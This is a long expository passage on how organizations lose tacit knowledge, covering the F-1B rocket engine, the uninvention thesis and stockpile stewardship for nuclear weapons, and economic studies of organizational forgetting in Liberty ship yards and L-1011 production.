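The first SLS rockets would use solid-fuel boosters adapted from the shuttle, but NASA expected to need stronger ones later. In April 2012, Pratt & Whitney Rocketdyne and the Alabama engineering firm Dynetics proposed a booster, later named Pyrios, with two updated F-1 engines. That October, NASA awarded a team led by Dynetics $73.3 million for 30 months of preliminary work on the engine and the booster's structure.

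The companies called the engine the F-1B and planned to keep the proven elements of the F-1 and the improvements of the F-1A, but they changed much of how it would be made. One major section went from 5,600 parts to 40, and Day says the engine would have needed no hand welding. The designers eliminated two of the most expensive components, including the large manifold that wrapped around the nozzle and fed turbine exhaust into it. A computer would have controlled most of the starting sequence, whereas in the F-1 each step mechanically set off the next. Operators would also have been able to throttle the engine down.

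Cost was the main reason for these changes. Steve Cook of Dynetics told SpaceNews that engineers "didn't worry about cost in the '60s, not like we have to today". But such changes can also get around the loss of tacit knowledge, because a designer can replace a part that depends on a lost welding skill with a casting that doesn't need it. The team would still have had to learn to make the new parts, and it planned tests of the turbine blades, the pump and eventually the whole power unit.

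The companies expected two Pyrios boosters to raise the payload of the largest SLS to 150 tonnes, 20 more than NASA required. NASA then stopped studying upgrades to the SLS, which left the F-1B with no rocket to fly on. The gas generator tests ended soon afterwards. Nothing in Day's account suggests the engineers had met a technical problem they could not solve.

### A different rocket for the same job

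The rocket the United States built instead, the Space Launch System (SLS), is based far more on the space shuttle than on the Saturn V. In 2010 Congress instructed NASA to develop the SLS and to use existing contracts, workers and hardware where it could. The SLS has solid boosters like the shuttle's and four shuttle engines, known as RS-25s, on its main stage. NASA had some of these engines left over but later had to pay to restart production. *NASA defends decision to restart RS-25 production, rejects alternatives* (NASASpaceflight, 2016) put the deal at $1.5 billion, including six new engines.

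The SLS is a substitute in the sense used for Fogbank, but so far only a partial one. The version that has flown can send about 27 tonnes to the Moon, while the Saturn V could send well over 40. The SLS cannot carry the astronauts' capsule and their lander together, as the Saturn V did, so the lander has to travel separately.

By 2022, NASA had spent more than $20 billion developing the rocket. That year, the agency's inspector general estimated that each of the first four missions would cost another $4.1 billion to build and launch, including $2.2 billion for the rocket and the rest for the capsule and ground systems.

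The SLS first flew in November 2022, about six years after the date Congress had set. That mission, Artemis I, sent an uncrewed capsule around the Moon. NASA designed Artemis II to take four astronauts around the Moon and left the landing to a later mission, which depends on a private company's lander. As of October 2026, no one has walked on the Moon since two Apollo 17 astronauts did in December 1972.

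### Lost knowledge or lack of money

NASA ended Saturn V production while the factories were running and the experts were still at work, so lost knowledge does not explain that gap. It had ordered 15 rockets and flew only 13, which left two that it could have used. Both ended up in pieces as museum exhibits, and some of the engines that Marshall later took apart had been meant for Apollo 18, which NASA cancelled in 1970. For a few years, then, the United States chose not to return to the Moon even though it still had the knowledge, people and rockets to do so.

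NASA's budget fits this explanation. It peaked at more than 4% of federal spending in the mid-1960s, during the race with the Soviet Union, and has been below 0.5% in recent years. The Space Exploration Initiative had lost its political support by the time Rocketdyne priced the F-1A, and the study of restarting the engine's production ended with it. The next lunar program was choosing engines in 2006 and was cancelled in 2010. In neither case did the United States commit to returning to the Moon and then find that it no longer had the knowledge to do so.

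Lost knowledge still mattered because it raised the cost of returning to the Moon, which affects a government's willingness to go. If the Saturn V had still been in production in 1992, supporters of a return would not have needed to ask for $315 million for the engine line alone, plus the cost of resuming production of the stages. But as with Fogbank, keeping the line open might have cost more than restarting it.

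The SLS first flew about 11 years after its announcement in 2011, although its designers began with tested engines and boosters. The Saturn V took about seven years from conception to first flight. Inexperience may partly explain the difference, since NASA had not developed a new large rocket since the shuttle in the 1970s. However, the SLS also had much less money each year than Apollo, and members of Congress who wanted to protect jobs in their states influenced its design. Nobody has separated the effects of these causes, so it is unclear how much lost skill contributed to the delay.

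## Whether nuclear weapons design can be forgotten

Fogbank was a single material used in a few types of warhead. In 1995, MacKenzie and Spinardi made the much broader claim that a country could forget how to design nuclear weapons altogether.

Most writers on nuclear policy assumed that nuclear weapons design could not be forgotten. One group of prominent American scholars compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire, which nobody can undo. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that the physics would survive, since textbooks all over the world contain it, but they thought designers also needed tacit knowledge. They argued that if design stopped and the designers had no successors to teach, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented in an important but qualified sense.

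MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, reprinted the article almost unchanged. Its argument has three premises:

1. Designers rely on judgement that they learn on the job and cannot fully write down.
2. They pass this judgement on only by working alongside newcomers, so it dies out if nobody is practising.
3. People who have tried to build weapons from other people's documents have had to recreate much of the skill themselves.

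If all three are true, then after a long enough break a country would still have the documents but could not use them straight away. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested two generations as an example of such a break.

### What designers said about their own judgement

The evidence for the first two premises comes mostly from interviews. MacKenzie and Spinardi spoke to nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories, mainly Los Alamos and Livermore. They asked about unclassified matters, such as how designers worked and what they relied on.

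By the late 1980s the laboratories had computer programs, called codes, for predicting how a weapon would behave. A modern code ran to between 100,000 and a million lines. Designers still needed judgement to use them, because every code, the interviewees insisted, was an approximation. They thought a prediction "pretty good" if the energy a test released came within 25% of it. An experienced designer had a feel for which parts of a code to trust. One had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't.

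Few people had this experience. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the country in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty in about 1976, and another put the number at around seventy. A newcomer with the right physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained.

Making the weapons took judgement too. Parts picked up small nicks and scratches, and throwing out or fully testing each one would have cost too much. So the plants sent reports to the laboratories, where designers decided whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore was handling 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon. According to an account of weapons production that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, documentation "has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication". Work on Fogbank showed the same problem.

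These witnesses had reasons to exaggerate. Some of what they said was part of a long campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and a profession under threat is likely to stress how hard it is to replace. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged both problems. They also noted that American designers had spent decades on sophisticated weapons with small margins for error, where everyone agreed that experience was essential. Simpler weapons have larger margins. MacKenzie and Spinardi then turned to the history of states that had built nuclear weapons for the first time, for evidence that did not depend on the designers' word.

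### Working from someone else's documents

The founders of Los Alamos badly underestimated the work needed to develop an atomic bomb. In May 1942 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, thought that about three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to join the laboratory because he thought designing a bomb would be easy once somebody had produced the material for it. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of whom worked on engineering tasks that the physicists had not foreseen.

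In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the first American bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, had already begun his own design but decided that a copy would be safer. Even with this description, his team took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. When he asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. His scientists knew little about mass production, so in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer joined as his deputy to manage it.

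Khariton later said that Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work". Khariton's team had to repeat the calculations and experiments. He had an obvious interest in crediting his own scientists, but the size of the effort shows that they did far more than follow instructions.

Britain too set out to copy the American bomb, and it had people as well as documents, since several British scientists had worked on the original. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that the British effort also took longer than the American one and ended with a significantly different design.

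They gave approximate dates for each successful program, from which one can work out how long each took:

| Country | Program began | First test or weapon | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 |
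| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 (not tested) | 8 |

If all the knowledge were on paper, one would expect later programs to be much faster than the first, but none was. However, the dates are weak evidence about tacit knowledge because programs could be slow for other reasons. Each state had to obtain nuclear material, which might have taken years even with perfect designers. In the Soviet Union, this meant creating an entire industry in a country ruined by war. Some governments were also in less of a hurry than others.

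Livermore is a better test case because it could get its material from existing plants. The laboratory opened in September 1952, and staff with the right clearance could read whatever Los Alamos had written. But few of them had designed a weapon before, and the staffs of the two laboratories disliked each other, which made it hard to learn in person. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, were humiliating failures. The first explosion was too weak to bring down the tower that held the device, and Los Alamos photographers took a picture of the tower before Livermore's staff could pull it down. A third test in 1954 released less than a tenth of the expected energy, and Livermore did not have a successful test until March 1955.

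Even this case is ambiguous, because Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos. The foreign programs, which had much less access to American experience, all seem to have succeeded with their first tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that these successes count against their argument.

In 1964 Livermore asked two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to see whether they could design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified information. Both had recently finished their doctorates, and neither had worked on weapons. Robert Selden, who had a similar background, later replaced Pipkorn. The Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to get the bomb, ended in 1967. The laboratory concluded that the physicists had produced a credible design.

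This is a serious problem for a strong version of the uninvention thesis. In the TEA laser study, no laboratory got a working laser from written sources alone. Here a very small group, with no designer to teach them, reached a plausible design in less time than an apprentice at Los Alamos would have needed to become useful. But they designed the weapon on paper, and most of what had surprised Oppenheimer and Khariton came when people tried to make things. Someone with experience also had to judge whether the design was credible. A country that had lost all its designers would have no one to do this and would have to find out by testing.

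MacKenzie and Spinardi qualified their argument in three ways. A restart team would know that the task was possible, which the first team did not. It could use skills from civilian nuclear power and other military work. There might also be a quicker way to make a crude weapon than any state had taken, though experts disagreed about this. Together with the Nth Country Experiment, these qualifications leave a more modest thesis. After a long halt, a state could probably still produce some sort of nuclear weapon, but it would need several years' work. A modern arsenal with small margins for error would be much harder to get back, because it depends on the long experience that the interviewees described.

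### Stopping the tests but keeping the laboratories

The United States soon began a partial trial of the idea. In June 1992 the government cancelled its orders for new nuclear weapons, and that September Congress imposed a moratorium on testing. *Representing Time* (McNamara 2002) describes test racks left to rust above the Nevada desert. The Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group critical of the laboratory, says that between 1989 and 1994 the weapons complex lost about a third of its designers and closed about 80% of its production facilities.

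The moratorium still allowed up to 15 tests, and the laboratories wanted them. In May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, invited their directors to Washington to explain why. She also invited three physicists who favoured a test ban and let the two sides argue in front of her. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who interviewed ten of the people present, describes the meeting in an essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* By all accounts the meeting went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon, one of them offered to keep the weapons reliable without testing if the laboratories got as much money as they had received for testing.

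This became stockpile stewardship, which the Department of Energy formally adopted in 1995. Staff inspect ageing weapons and take some apart. They also run computer simulations, carry out experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and study the records of old tests. The laboratories got new equipment, including some of the world's most powerful computers and, at Livermore, the world's most powerful laser. The budget began at $4.5 billion a year and had passed $8 billion by the time of Gusterson's essay, in about 2015.

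Most of that money would have been needed to look after the weapons anyway, so it should not be counted as the cost of preserving knowledge. But it also paid people who might otherwise have left to do work close enough to their old jobs to keep some of their skills in use. NNSA later did the same on a much smaller scale when it paid Pantex to wait for Fogbank.

The laboratories also tried to save what older staff knew before they retired. From the mid-1990s, they recorded interviews with experienced designers and engineers and gathered old reports and test data into classified archives. Gusterson (2005) describes scientists trying to use modern physics to make sense of test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had been "long buried in dusty filing cabinets".

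An archive like this is more useful to people still working on weapons than to somebody who opens it two generations later, with no designers left to ask about it. A working designer can compare a new simulation with the result of a 1962 test, notice that they disagree, and ask a retired colleague why.

### How newcomers learned without tests

Gusterson arrived at Livermore in 1987 as a graduate student, and McNamara, another anthropologist, came to Los Alamos ten years later. Both concluded that the laboratories had relied mainly on nuclear tests to train people as well as to check weapons.

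McNamara describes a cycle of designing, building and testing experimental devices that continued throughout the Cold War. Each cycle could last three to five years and brought together theoretical and experimental physicists, engineers of several kinds, materials experts, machinists and technicians. Newcomers learned by taking part. Because the projects overlapped, one was always at an early stage and another nearly ready, so every skill was in regular use.

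Testing also showed whose judgement was good. Gusterson wrote that the people at Livermore were being tested as much as the weapons. A designer told him that perhaps one proposal in twenty got as far as a full test, and that he had seen men cry over how colleagues received their ideas. A designer whose device worked gained authority that he could not get from a qualification.

When the tests stopped, this way of assessing people stopped too. A senior designer whom McNamara calls Robert pointed out that lawyers have the bar exam and doctors have medical boards, but weapons designers had had only the tests. Experts from the laboratories still met once a year to certify that the weapons would work, which he called a paper exercise. He said nobody was certifying the experts and asked, "who will certify their replacements?"

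Designers had also stopped inventing weapons and now spent their time deciding whether defects in old ones were serious enough to matter. A member of one design group told McNamara, "We are assessors," though some of his colleagues disliked the idea. An assessor still needs to understand how a weapon works, but he has less chance to discover his mistakes, which may never come to light without the desert tests that used to expose bad designs.

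The United States had stopped testing before, for three years from 1958, and some senior staff left the laboratories towards the end. People who had worked there told MacKenzie and Spinardi that within those three years the remaining staff, especially the younger ones, began to trust the codes too much. After the break, an underground test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated the effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many of the weapons in the stockpile. The designers of the early 1990s believed that they now understood that problem, and their codes were much better, but they also said that the weapons of 1958 had been more forgiving than their own.

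In 1995 a senior designer expressed the same worry to Gusterson, comparing an inexperienced designer using a code to a drunk driver who is confident in judgement he doesn't have. A 2012 government report noted that experiments with Livermore's new laser, the National Ignition Facility, were releasing less energy than the codes had predicted. By late 2012 the facility was supposed to have got more energy out of a fusion experiment than the laser put in, but it did so only in December 2022. The experiments showed that the codes were wrong and gave the scientists ten years of practice in finding out why. This provided some of the training that designers used to get from nuclear tests, although the scientists were working on laboratory experiments rather than weapons.

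Gusterson thought that Livermore had, through stewardship, found new forms of apprenticeship and new ways to rank its experts. Los Alamos set up a formal course for new designers, called TITANS. On Gusterson's last visit to Livermore, the designers told him they were very confident in the weapons because the experiments and the codes gave consistent results and the designers largely agreed with one another. Agreement among the designers is less reassuring if the younger ones all learned from the same codes and the same few teachers.

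### Whether the knowledge vanished or changed

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, replied to the uninvention thesis. He argued that the knowledge behind nuclear weapons was spread over many specialties, so designers held only part of it, and that it also depended on specialists' ability to work together. In his view, this knowledge changed when testing ended but did not disappear.

This shifts attention away from the few dozen people whom MacKenzie and Spinardi worried about. If Sims is right, a laboratory can survive the retirement of its most experienced designers, as long as the other specialists remain and still have work that requires them to cooperate. There was plenty of such work after 1992. When an inspector found that a part had changed with age, materials experts had to explain the change, computer scientists had to represent it in a code, and designers had to decide whether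 it mattered. They learned things about old weapons that nobody had needed to know when the government replaced each type after 15 to 20 years.

On the same view, a halt that breaks up the organization looks more dangerous, because it would destroy the working relationships even if every specialist were still alive and had kept his notes. Sims expects that if all the laboratories and plants closed, nuclear weapons would be uninvented within a generation or two, which is very close to what MacKenzie and Spinardi had said. He disagreed with them about what was happening at the laboratories in the 1990s, but much less about what would happen if the laboratories closed.

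McNamara's later *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), which draws on six years at Los Alamos, supports Sims on the first point. Staff there joked about being dinosaurs. One senior engineer, whose office was covered in souvenirs of twenty years of tests, asked her "how do you save a dying culture?" and suggested that anthropologists had helped Native Americans preserve their stories. He worried that his younger colleagues might not be able to carry out a test if asked.

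But nearly 15 years after the moratorium, McNamara judged the American weapons programs "remarkably healthy". Although many of the most experienced people had gone, nobody was openly questioning whether the weapons would work. Congress was even considering the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which the laboratories intended to certify without testing it. Her explanation was that MacKenzie and Spinardi had taken too narrow a view of tacit knowledge. The staff saw themselves as members of a community with an important job, which gave them a reason to find new ways of doing it.

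Her evidence is about the community's confidence, though, which could be misplaced. Ray Kidder, a Livermore designer, had been one of the three physicists on the other side of O'Leary's meeting, so he had good reason to want the new system to succeed, but he came to criticize it. He had expected the laboratories to replace ageing weapons with identical copies of successfully tested designs, which is closer to what Russia did. Instead, they refurbished weapons in ways that gradually changed them, and relied on their scientists' judgement that the changes were harmless.

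Kidder's plan would have relied less on designers but much more on factories. Exact copies are hard to make because parts suppliers close and safety rules change. The new Fogbank was meant to be identical to the original, but at first it was not. Under either plan, someone has to judge whether a small difference matters, and without a nuclear test it is hard to know how good that person's judgment is.

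### Test experience after 34 years

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in September 1992. A physicist who joined a laboratory that year at 27 would be 61 in 2026. One who had already completed the ten years of training that some interviewees thought necessary would be about 71. So any designer who was fully trained by that standard when testing ended has probably retired or will soon, although the laboratories can still ask retired staff for advice.

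MacKenzie and Spinardi's two-generation halt would last perhaps 50 or 60 years, and the United States is more than halfway there, counting only testing. But their argument depended on design ending and nobody training successors, whereas design work continued and successors were trained. The people who maintain the weapons today have spent whole careers on the work and learned it from people who had tested them. The laboratories now have to rely on these people, who have not run a test themselves, to teach the newest staff.

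Carrying out a nuclear test takes different skills from understanding a weapon, because people must prepare a deep hole, seal it, and take measurements in a very short time. NNSA's stewardship plan for fiscal year 2018 estimated that a fully instrumented test would take 24 to 36 months to prepare, and that a very simple one might be possible in 6 to 10 months. The longer estimate matters more for preserving knowledge, because a simple test would show little more than that the weapon had exploded.

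In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the country to resume testing its nuclear weapons. A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The laboratories have done such tests all along, including underground experiments with plutonium in Nevada. These have kept some of the skills for a full test in use, but probably not all of them, and the engineer who worried about his younger colleagues would have more reason to worry now.

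Los Alamos keeps its old records in a classified library, the National Security Research Center, where staff are scanning documents and films from the testing years. Scanning protects the contents from decay and makes them easier to search. The collection is most valuable while there are still people who remember enough to explain unclear records, such as a badly labelled graph.

### Forgetting as a way to disarm

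People who want to abolish nuclear weapons may see the loss of knowledge that laboratory staff treat as a danger as an achievement. Nick Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* describes the erosion of tacit knowledge as part of deliberately "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with new forms of governance and changes in how people talk about nuclear weapons.

MacKenzie and Spinardi cautiously proposed a similar idea in 1995. They compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down without stopping them. After a long halt, a state that wanted to rearm would need several years and a large staff, especially if it also had to produce new nuclear material. In a world with open borders and good intelligence agencies, others might well notice before it finished. South Africa's program was small and secret, yet American intelligence knew about it and followed it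 in some detail.

Forgetting does not have to be complete to help disarmament. A delay of three years would not ensure that nobody ever builds another bomb, but it could give other countries enough time to object. This makes the disarmament version of the thesis easier to defend than the claim that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, and more consistent with the Nth Country Experiment. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought forgetting would help disarmament only if nuclear materials were strictly controlled and states really changed their view of their own interests.

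The people who know how to build nuclear weapons are also the best people to take them apart safely and to check that other countries have done so, which makes it hard to decide when to let them go. A government that dismissed its experts too early would have old weapons that nobody fully understood. If it kept the experts until the last warhead was gone, they could still rebuild the arsenal for some years afterwards.

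Stockpile stewardship has sustained a community of weapons scientists for more than thirty years through simulations, experiments and old data. A state that gave up every warhead could keep funding much the same work, perhaps as fusion research or as expertise for inspections, and its scientists would forget far more slowly than if the work had stopped. To judge how quickly a country could rearm, inspectors would therefore have to look at whom it was employing and training, as well as what it had destroyed.

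## How fast organizations and teams lose skill

Nobody has measured how quickly weapons designers lose their judgement, and the two generations that MacKenzie and Spinardi mentioned were only an example. Economists have tried to measure forgetting in factories, because a factory makes the same product many times and records the hours each one takes. If the hours go up after a slow period, the factory may have lost skill.

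Estimates of how fast organizations lose skill vary widely. One study of the shipyards that built American cargo ships in the Second World War found that a yard lost up to a quarter of its experience every month. A researcher who later studied the same yards thought the loss might be zero.

### The learning curve

In 1936 T. P. Wright reported that the labour, materials and overheads needed for each aircraft fell as a manufacturer built more of them. Engineers came to use "20% learning curve" to mean that the cost of an aircraft falls by 20% each time the total number built doubles. If the tenth aircraft takes 100,000 labour hours, the twentieth should take about 80,000 and the fortieth about 64,000. Savings slow because each doubling takes longer than the last.

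Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* describes two ways that production improves with experience. In chemical plants and semiconductor factories, engineers study the output and keep adjusting the process. In shipbuilding and aircraft assembly, workers mostly get faster by repeating their tasks. If everybody leaves, the organization keeps the adjustments made to its machines but loses the speed its workers gained through practice.

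The ordinary learning curve accounts for neither this difference nor the passage of time. It counts every unit equally, however long ago the company made it. It therefore implies, implausibly, that a plant that built 100 aircraft and then closed for twenty years would build the 101st as cheaply as if it had never closed. Benkard points out that the many 747s Boeing built in the early 1970s can hardly have affected its costs in the 1990s as much as the ones it had built recently, since few of the earlier workers would still have been there.

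### Adding forgetting to the curve

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple proposed a version of the curve in which experience wears away, in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990). It has two equations:

K(t) = r·K(t−1) + output(t−1)

unit cost(t) = A·K(t)^(−b)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- t is the month.
- K(t) is the organization's experience at the start of month t, counted in units of product.
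- output(t−1) is the number of units it made in the month before.
- r is the share of experience that it keeps from one month to the next, between 0 and 1. If r is 1, it forgets nothing, and K is simply everything it has ever made.
- unit cost(t) is the cost of making one unit in month t, which most studies measure in hours of labour.
- A is what a unit would cost with an experience of exactly one unit.
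- b is the strength of learning. Doubling K multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so a 20% learning curve has a b of about 0.32.

During a halt, the organization produces nothing, and its experience, K, shrinks to r times its previous value each month. After n months, the organization has a fraction r^n of the experience it had when the halt began, and its unit cost has risen by a factor of r^(−nb).

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a factory has a 20% learning curve. It has produced at a steady rate for so long that the experience it gains each month just replaces what it loses. It then stops production for 24 months and immediately resumes at its old rate.

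| r | Experience left after the halt | Unit cost at restart | Unit cost six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 79% | 8% higher | 7.5% higher |
| 0.96 | 38% | 37% higher | 24% higher |
| 0.75 | 0.1% | about 9 times as high | 6.5% higher |

With the learning rate fixed, the cost at restart depends entirely on r, the share retained each month. Keeping 96% instead of 99% makes little difference over one month, but over 24 months it turns a small cost into a serious one.

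More surprisingly, the last column shows that six months after the restart, the factory that forgets fastest has the lowest extra cost of the three. When r is 0.75, a factory's working experience amounts to only about four months of output even if it never stops, so it has little to rebuild. When r is 0.96, working experience amounts to about 25 months of output, and a restarted factory needs 17 months to make up half of what it lost. Very fast forgetting would therefore do great harm at the restart but fairly little soon afterwards. In practice the recovery would take longer, because a factory that needs nine times as many hours per unit can't return to its old output at once.

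### The Liberty ships

Argote, Beckman and Epple estimated r from the records of American yards that built Liberty ships, the standard wartime cargo ships. These records suit the purpose well because more than a dozen yards built ships to the same basic design. The researchers related each yard's monthly output to its labour and past production, and looked for the value of r that fitted best.

They concluded that yards lost knowledge quickly. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes César Hidalgo, who studies how knowledge spreads through economies, as putting their estimate at a loss of 15% to 25% a month. At 25% a month, a yard would keep only about 3% of its experience after a year without production. They also found that yards that started later were more productive from the start, but once running, a yard gained little from other yards' experience.

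A 97% loss in a year is hard to take literally. A yard that closed for a year would still have its drawings and cranes, and could probably rehire some of its workers, yet by this estimate it would have lost almost all the skill it had gained.

The economist Peter Thompson studied the same ships using better data from the National Archives. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), he added figures on the yards' investment in equipment, which changed the estimates of learning. Some of the productivity gains attributed to experience may have come from new machinery. He also found that part of the rise in productivity came from building lower-quality ships.

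In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) reported much lower rates of forgetting than earlier estimates, and thought they "may well be zero". He was able to control for changes in the mix of products, which can look like forgetting in data on Liberty ships alone. If a yard moves some of its people to another kind of vessel, for example, it makes fewer Liberty ships and may also make them less efficiently for a while.

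Hidalgo gives Thompson's result as a loss of 3% to 6% a month, which means a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. Thompson's results may have varied because he tried several forms of the learning curve, but his own summary is the safer guide. By either account, the original estimate for these yards was far too high.

### The airliner that became harder to build

Benkard studied the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner of which Lockheed built 250 between 1970 and 1984. It competed with the very similar McDonnell Douglas DC-10 at a time when airlines' orders rose and fell sharply, and Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year. The uneven output hurt Lockheed, which lost several billion dollars on the program, but it helped Benkard's study because forgetting is easiest to detect when output varies.

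Lockheed gave him the direct labour hours for each aircraft, with complete data for the first 238. At first the hours followed a classic learning curve. The 112th aircraft, built in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Then the hours began to rise, although Lockheed's total experience, as usually measured, was still growing. They reached a second peak with the 181st aircraft, finished in March 1980.

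Hours per aircraft peaked when output had recovered, not when it was lowest, which is evidence against the explanation that Lockheed kept idle workers on the payroll during the slump. Benkard also tested whether a strike in late 1977, the cost of changing the production rate or the prices of materials explained the rise in hours, and none did. When he allowed for experience being lost over time, the unexplained variation fell by roughly three-quarters.

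Benkard's preferred estimate of r, the share of experience retained from one month to the next, was 0.96, so 61% of Lockheed's experience would survive a year. When he added only forgetting to the ordinary learning curve, he got 0.952. The estimates differ because the preferred one also accounts for a new version of the aircraft, with a shorter fuselage, that Lockheed introduced in 1978 while labour hours were already rising. Experience with one version counted for only about 70% as much when building the other. Benkard estimated that the first aircraft of the new version took about 25% more labour than another of the old version would have.

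This is surprisingly little carry-over between two similar aircraft built in the same plants at the same time. It suggests that a restart team will lose some of its remaining experience if it modernizes the product, even when the change makes sense for other reasons.

Benkard thinks much of the forgetting came from layoffs and the way the union contract handled them. When Lockheed cut jobs, a senior worker could take the job of a more junior one, who could then displace somebody else. When it expanded, it had to fill vacancies from inside where possible, which opened other jobs to fill. A single opening could move as many as ten people. Lockheed therefore kept having to retrain workers who had never left. Its managers disliked the arrangement so much that they provoked the 1977 strike in a failed attempt to end it.

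A company can evidently lose a skill even when none of its workers has forgotten anything. Individual forgetting may also have contributed, because a team might spend four weeks on one assembly and so did some tasks only rarely.

Benkard's estimates show why it is risky to change r and leave b alone, as in the illustrative example above. Researchers estimate the two together. If experience is lost over time, learning has to be stronger to produce the same observed fall in costs. Benkard estimated b at 0.63, which means that doubling experience cuts labour by about 35%. With both of his estimates, a two-year halt would raise the labour needed by about 85%, compared with 37% in the example.

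His results also suggest that slow production preserves skill rather poorly. He calculated that if Lockheed had built only one version and made 40 a year instead of 20, each aircraft would have taken about 13% less labour on average. With the example's 20% learning curve and an r of 0.96, a factory that ran at a tenth of its old rate for two years would return with costs about 30% higher, only slightly better than the 37% after a complete stop. The slow factory's advantage grows with time, because its experience eventually settles at a tenth of its old level while the closed factory's keeps shrinking.

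### A challenge from McDonnell Douglas

The strongest criticism of Benkard's conclusion comes from Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012). In *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, they argued that economists had overstated organizational forgetting and that simpler explanations fitted at least as well. Clement (2011) describes their work in *Is forgetting a problem?* Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner in the 1980s at McDonnell Douglas, the maker of the competing aircraft, so they knew what happened on an assembly line when production slowed.

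Kleiner and his colleagues first looked at strikes. During a strike, workers are away and may lose some of their skill, while supervisors and managers take over their jobs on the line. On both the MD-80 and the L-1011, costs rose slightly around the time of a strike and soon returned to normal. They took this as a sign that individuals had forgotten a little and the organization had forgotten almost nothing.

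This test is weaker than it looks. The 1977 strike at Lockheed lasted three months. Even if production had stopped completely, Benkard's estimates imply that labour would have risen by only about 8%, which an observer could reasonably call slight. The quick return to normal fits his model less well, because the model implies that the lost experience would have taken more than a year to rebuild. But supervisors were building aircraft during the strikes, so there may have been little to recover from.

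Their second argument is better. They built a model of MD-80 costs that included strikes, shortages of parts, and airliners grounded for maintenance. An airline with a grounded aircraft may insist that the manufacturer take a part from an unfinished one. The model followed the actual costs closely, including when they rose as the company increased production to meet new orders. Benkard had explained the same pattern by forgetting. When they applied the model to the L-1011, forgetting again had a much smaller role, though they had to use a substitute measure of parts shortages because Lockheed's data were not available.

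A restarted line may be inefficient because its workers have forgotten or because its suppliers can't keep up. Both add to the restart cost, so someone planning a halt may not care much which it is, but the two problems need different remedies. A stock of spare parts would solve the supply problem that Kleiner and colleagues describe but not the forgetting that Benkard describes.

### Why the estimates disagree

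The table below lists the main estimates. Its last column is calculated from the formula, again assuming a 20% learning curve so that the estimates can be compared.

| Source of the estimate | r | Experience left after a year's halt | Unit cost after a two-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple on Liberty ships | 0.75 to 0.85 | 3% to 14% | 3.5 to 9 times as high |
| Thompson on Liberty ships, as Hidalgo reports it | 0.94 to 0.97 | 48% to 69% | 27% to 61% higher |
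| Thompson on Liberty ships, in his own summary | possibly 1 | possibly all | possibly no higher |
| Benkard on the L-1011 | 0.952 to 0.960 | 55% to 61% | 37% to 46% higher |

Researchers infer r from rising or flattening costs, so they can mistake anything else that raises costs for forgetting if they don't account for it. Estimated forgetting was smaller when Thompson used records of the product mix and when Kleiner and colleagues used records of missing parts, which is a reason to suspect that the remaining estimates of forgetting are also somewhat too high.

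Steady production makes forgetting harder to measure, because its effects can be difficult to separate from those of learning. Benkard notes that figures from a military program might fit either a 20% learning rate with no forgetting or a 25% learning rate with 5% forgetting. In his model, costs under steady production eventually stop falling because the factory loses experience as fast as it gains it. But costs would also stop falling in a factory that lost no experience and had run out of things to improve. The two factories' records would be nearly identical until production stopped.

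Some of the disagreement may also reflect real differences in how fast organizations forget. One with Lockheed's layoff rules should forget faster than one that keeps its people in the same jobs. Benkard suspects that a company can raise its own r by avoiding layoffs when work is short, or by arranging to get the same people back.

Thompson has come to question the evidence for organizational learning as well as the estimates of forgetting. Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright himself took care not to call his result a learning curve. Costs can fall as output grows for reasons unrelated to what an organization knows, such as better equipment, and Thompson argues that direct evidence of learning by organizations is still lacking. If he is right, some of the experience counted as lost in these models never existed.

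### A second shift in a car plant

In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (2013), Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson looked more directly at where a factory's knowledge was. They counted the defects at each stage as an assembly plant began making a new model of car. Defects per car fell by about 70% in the first eight weeks.

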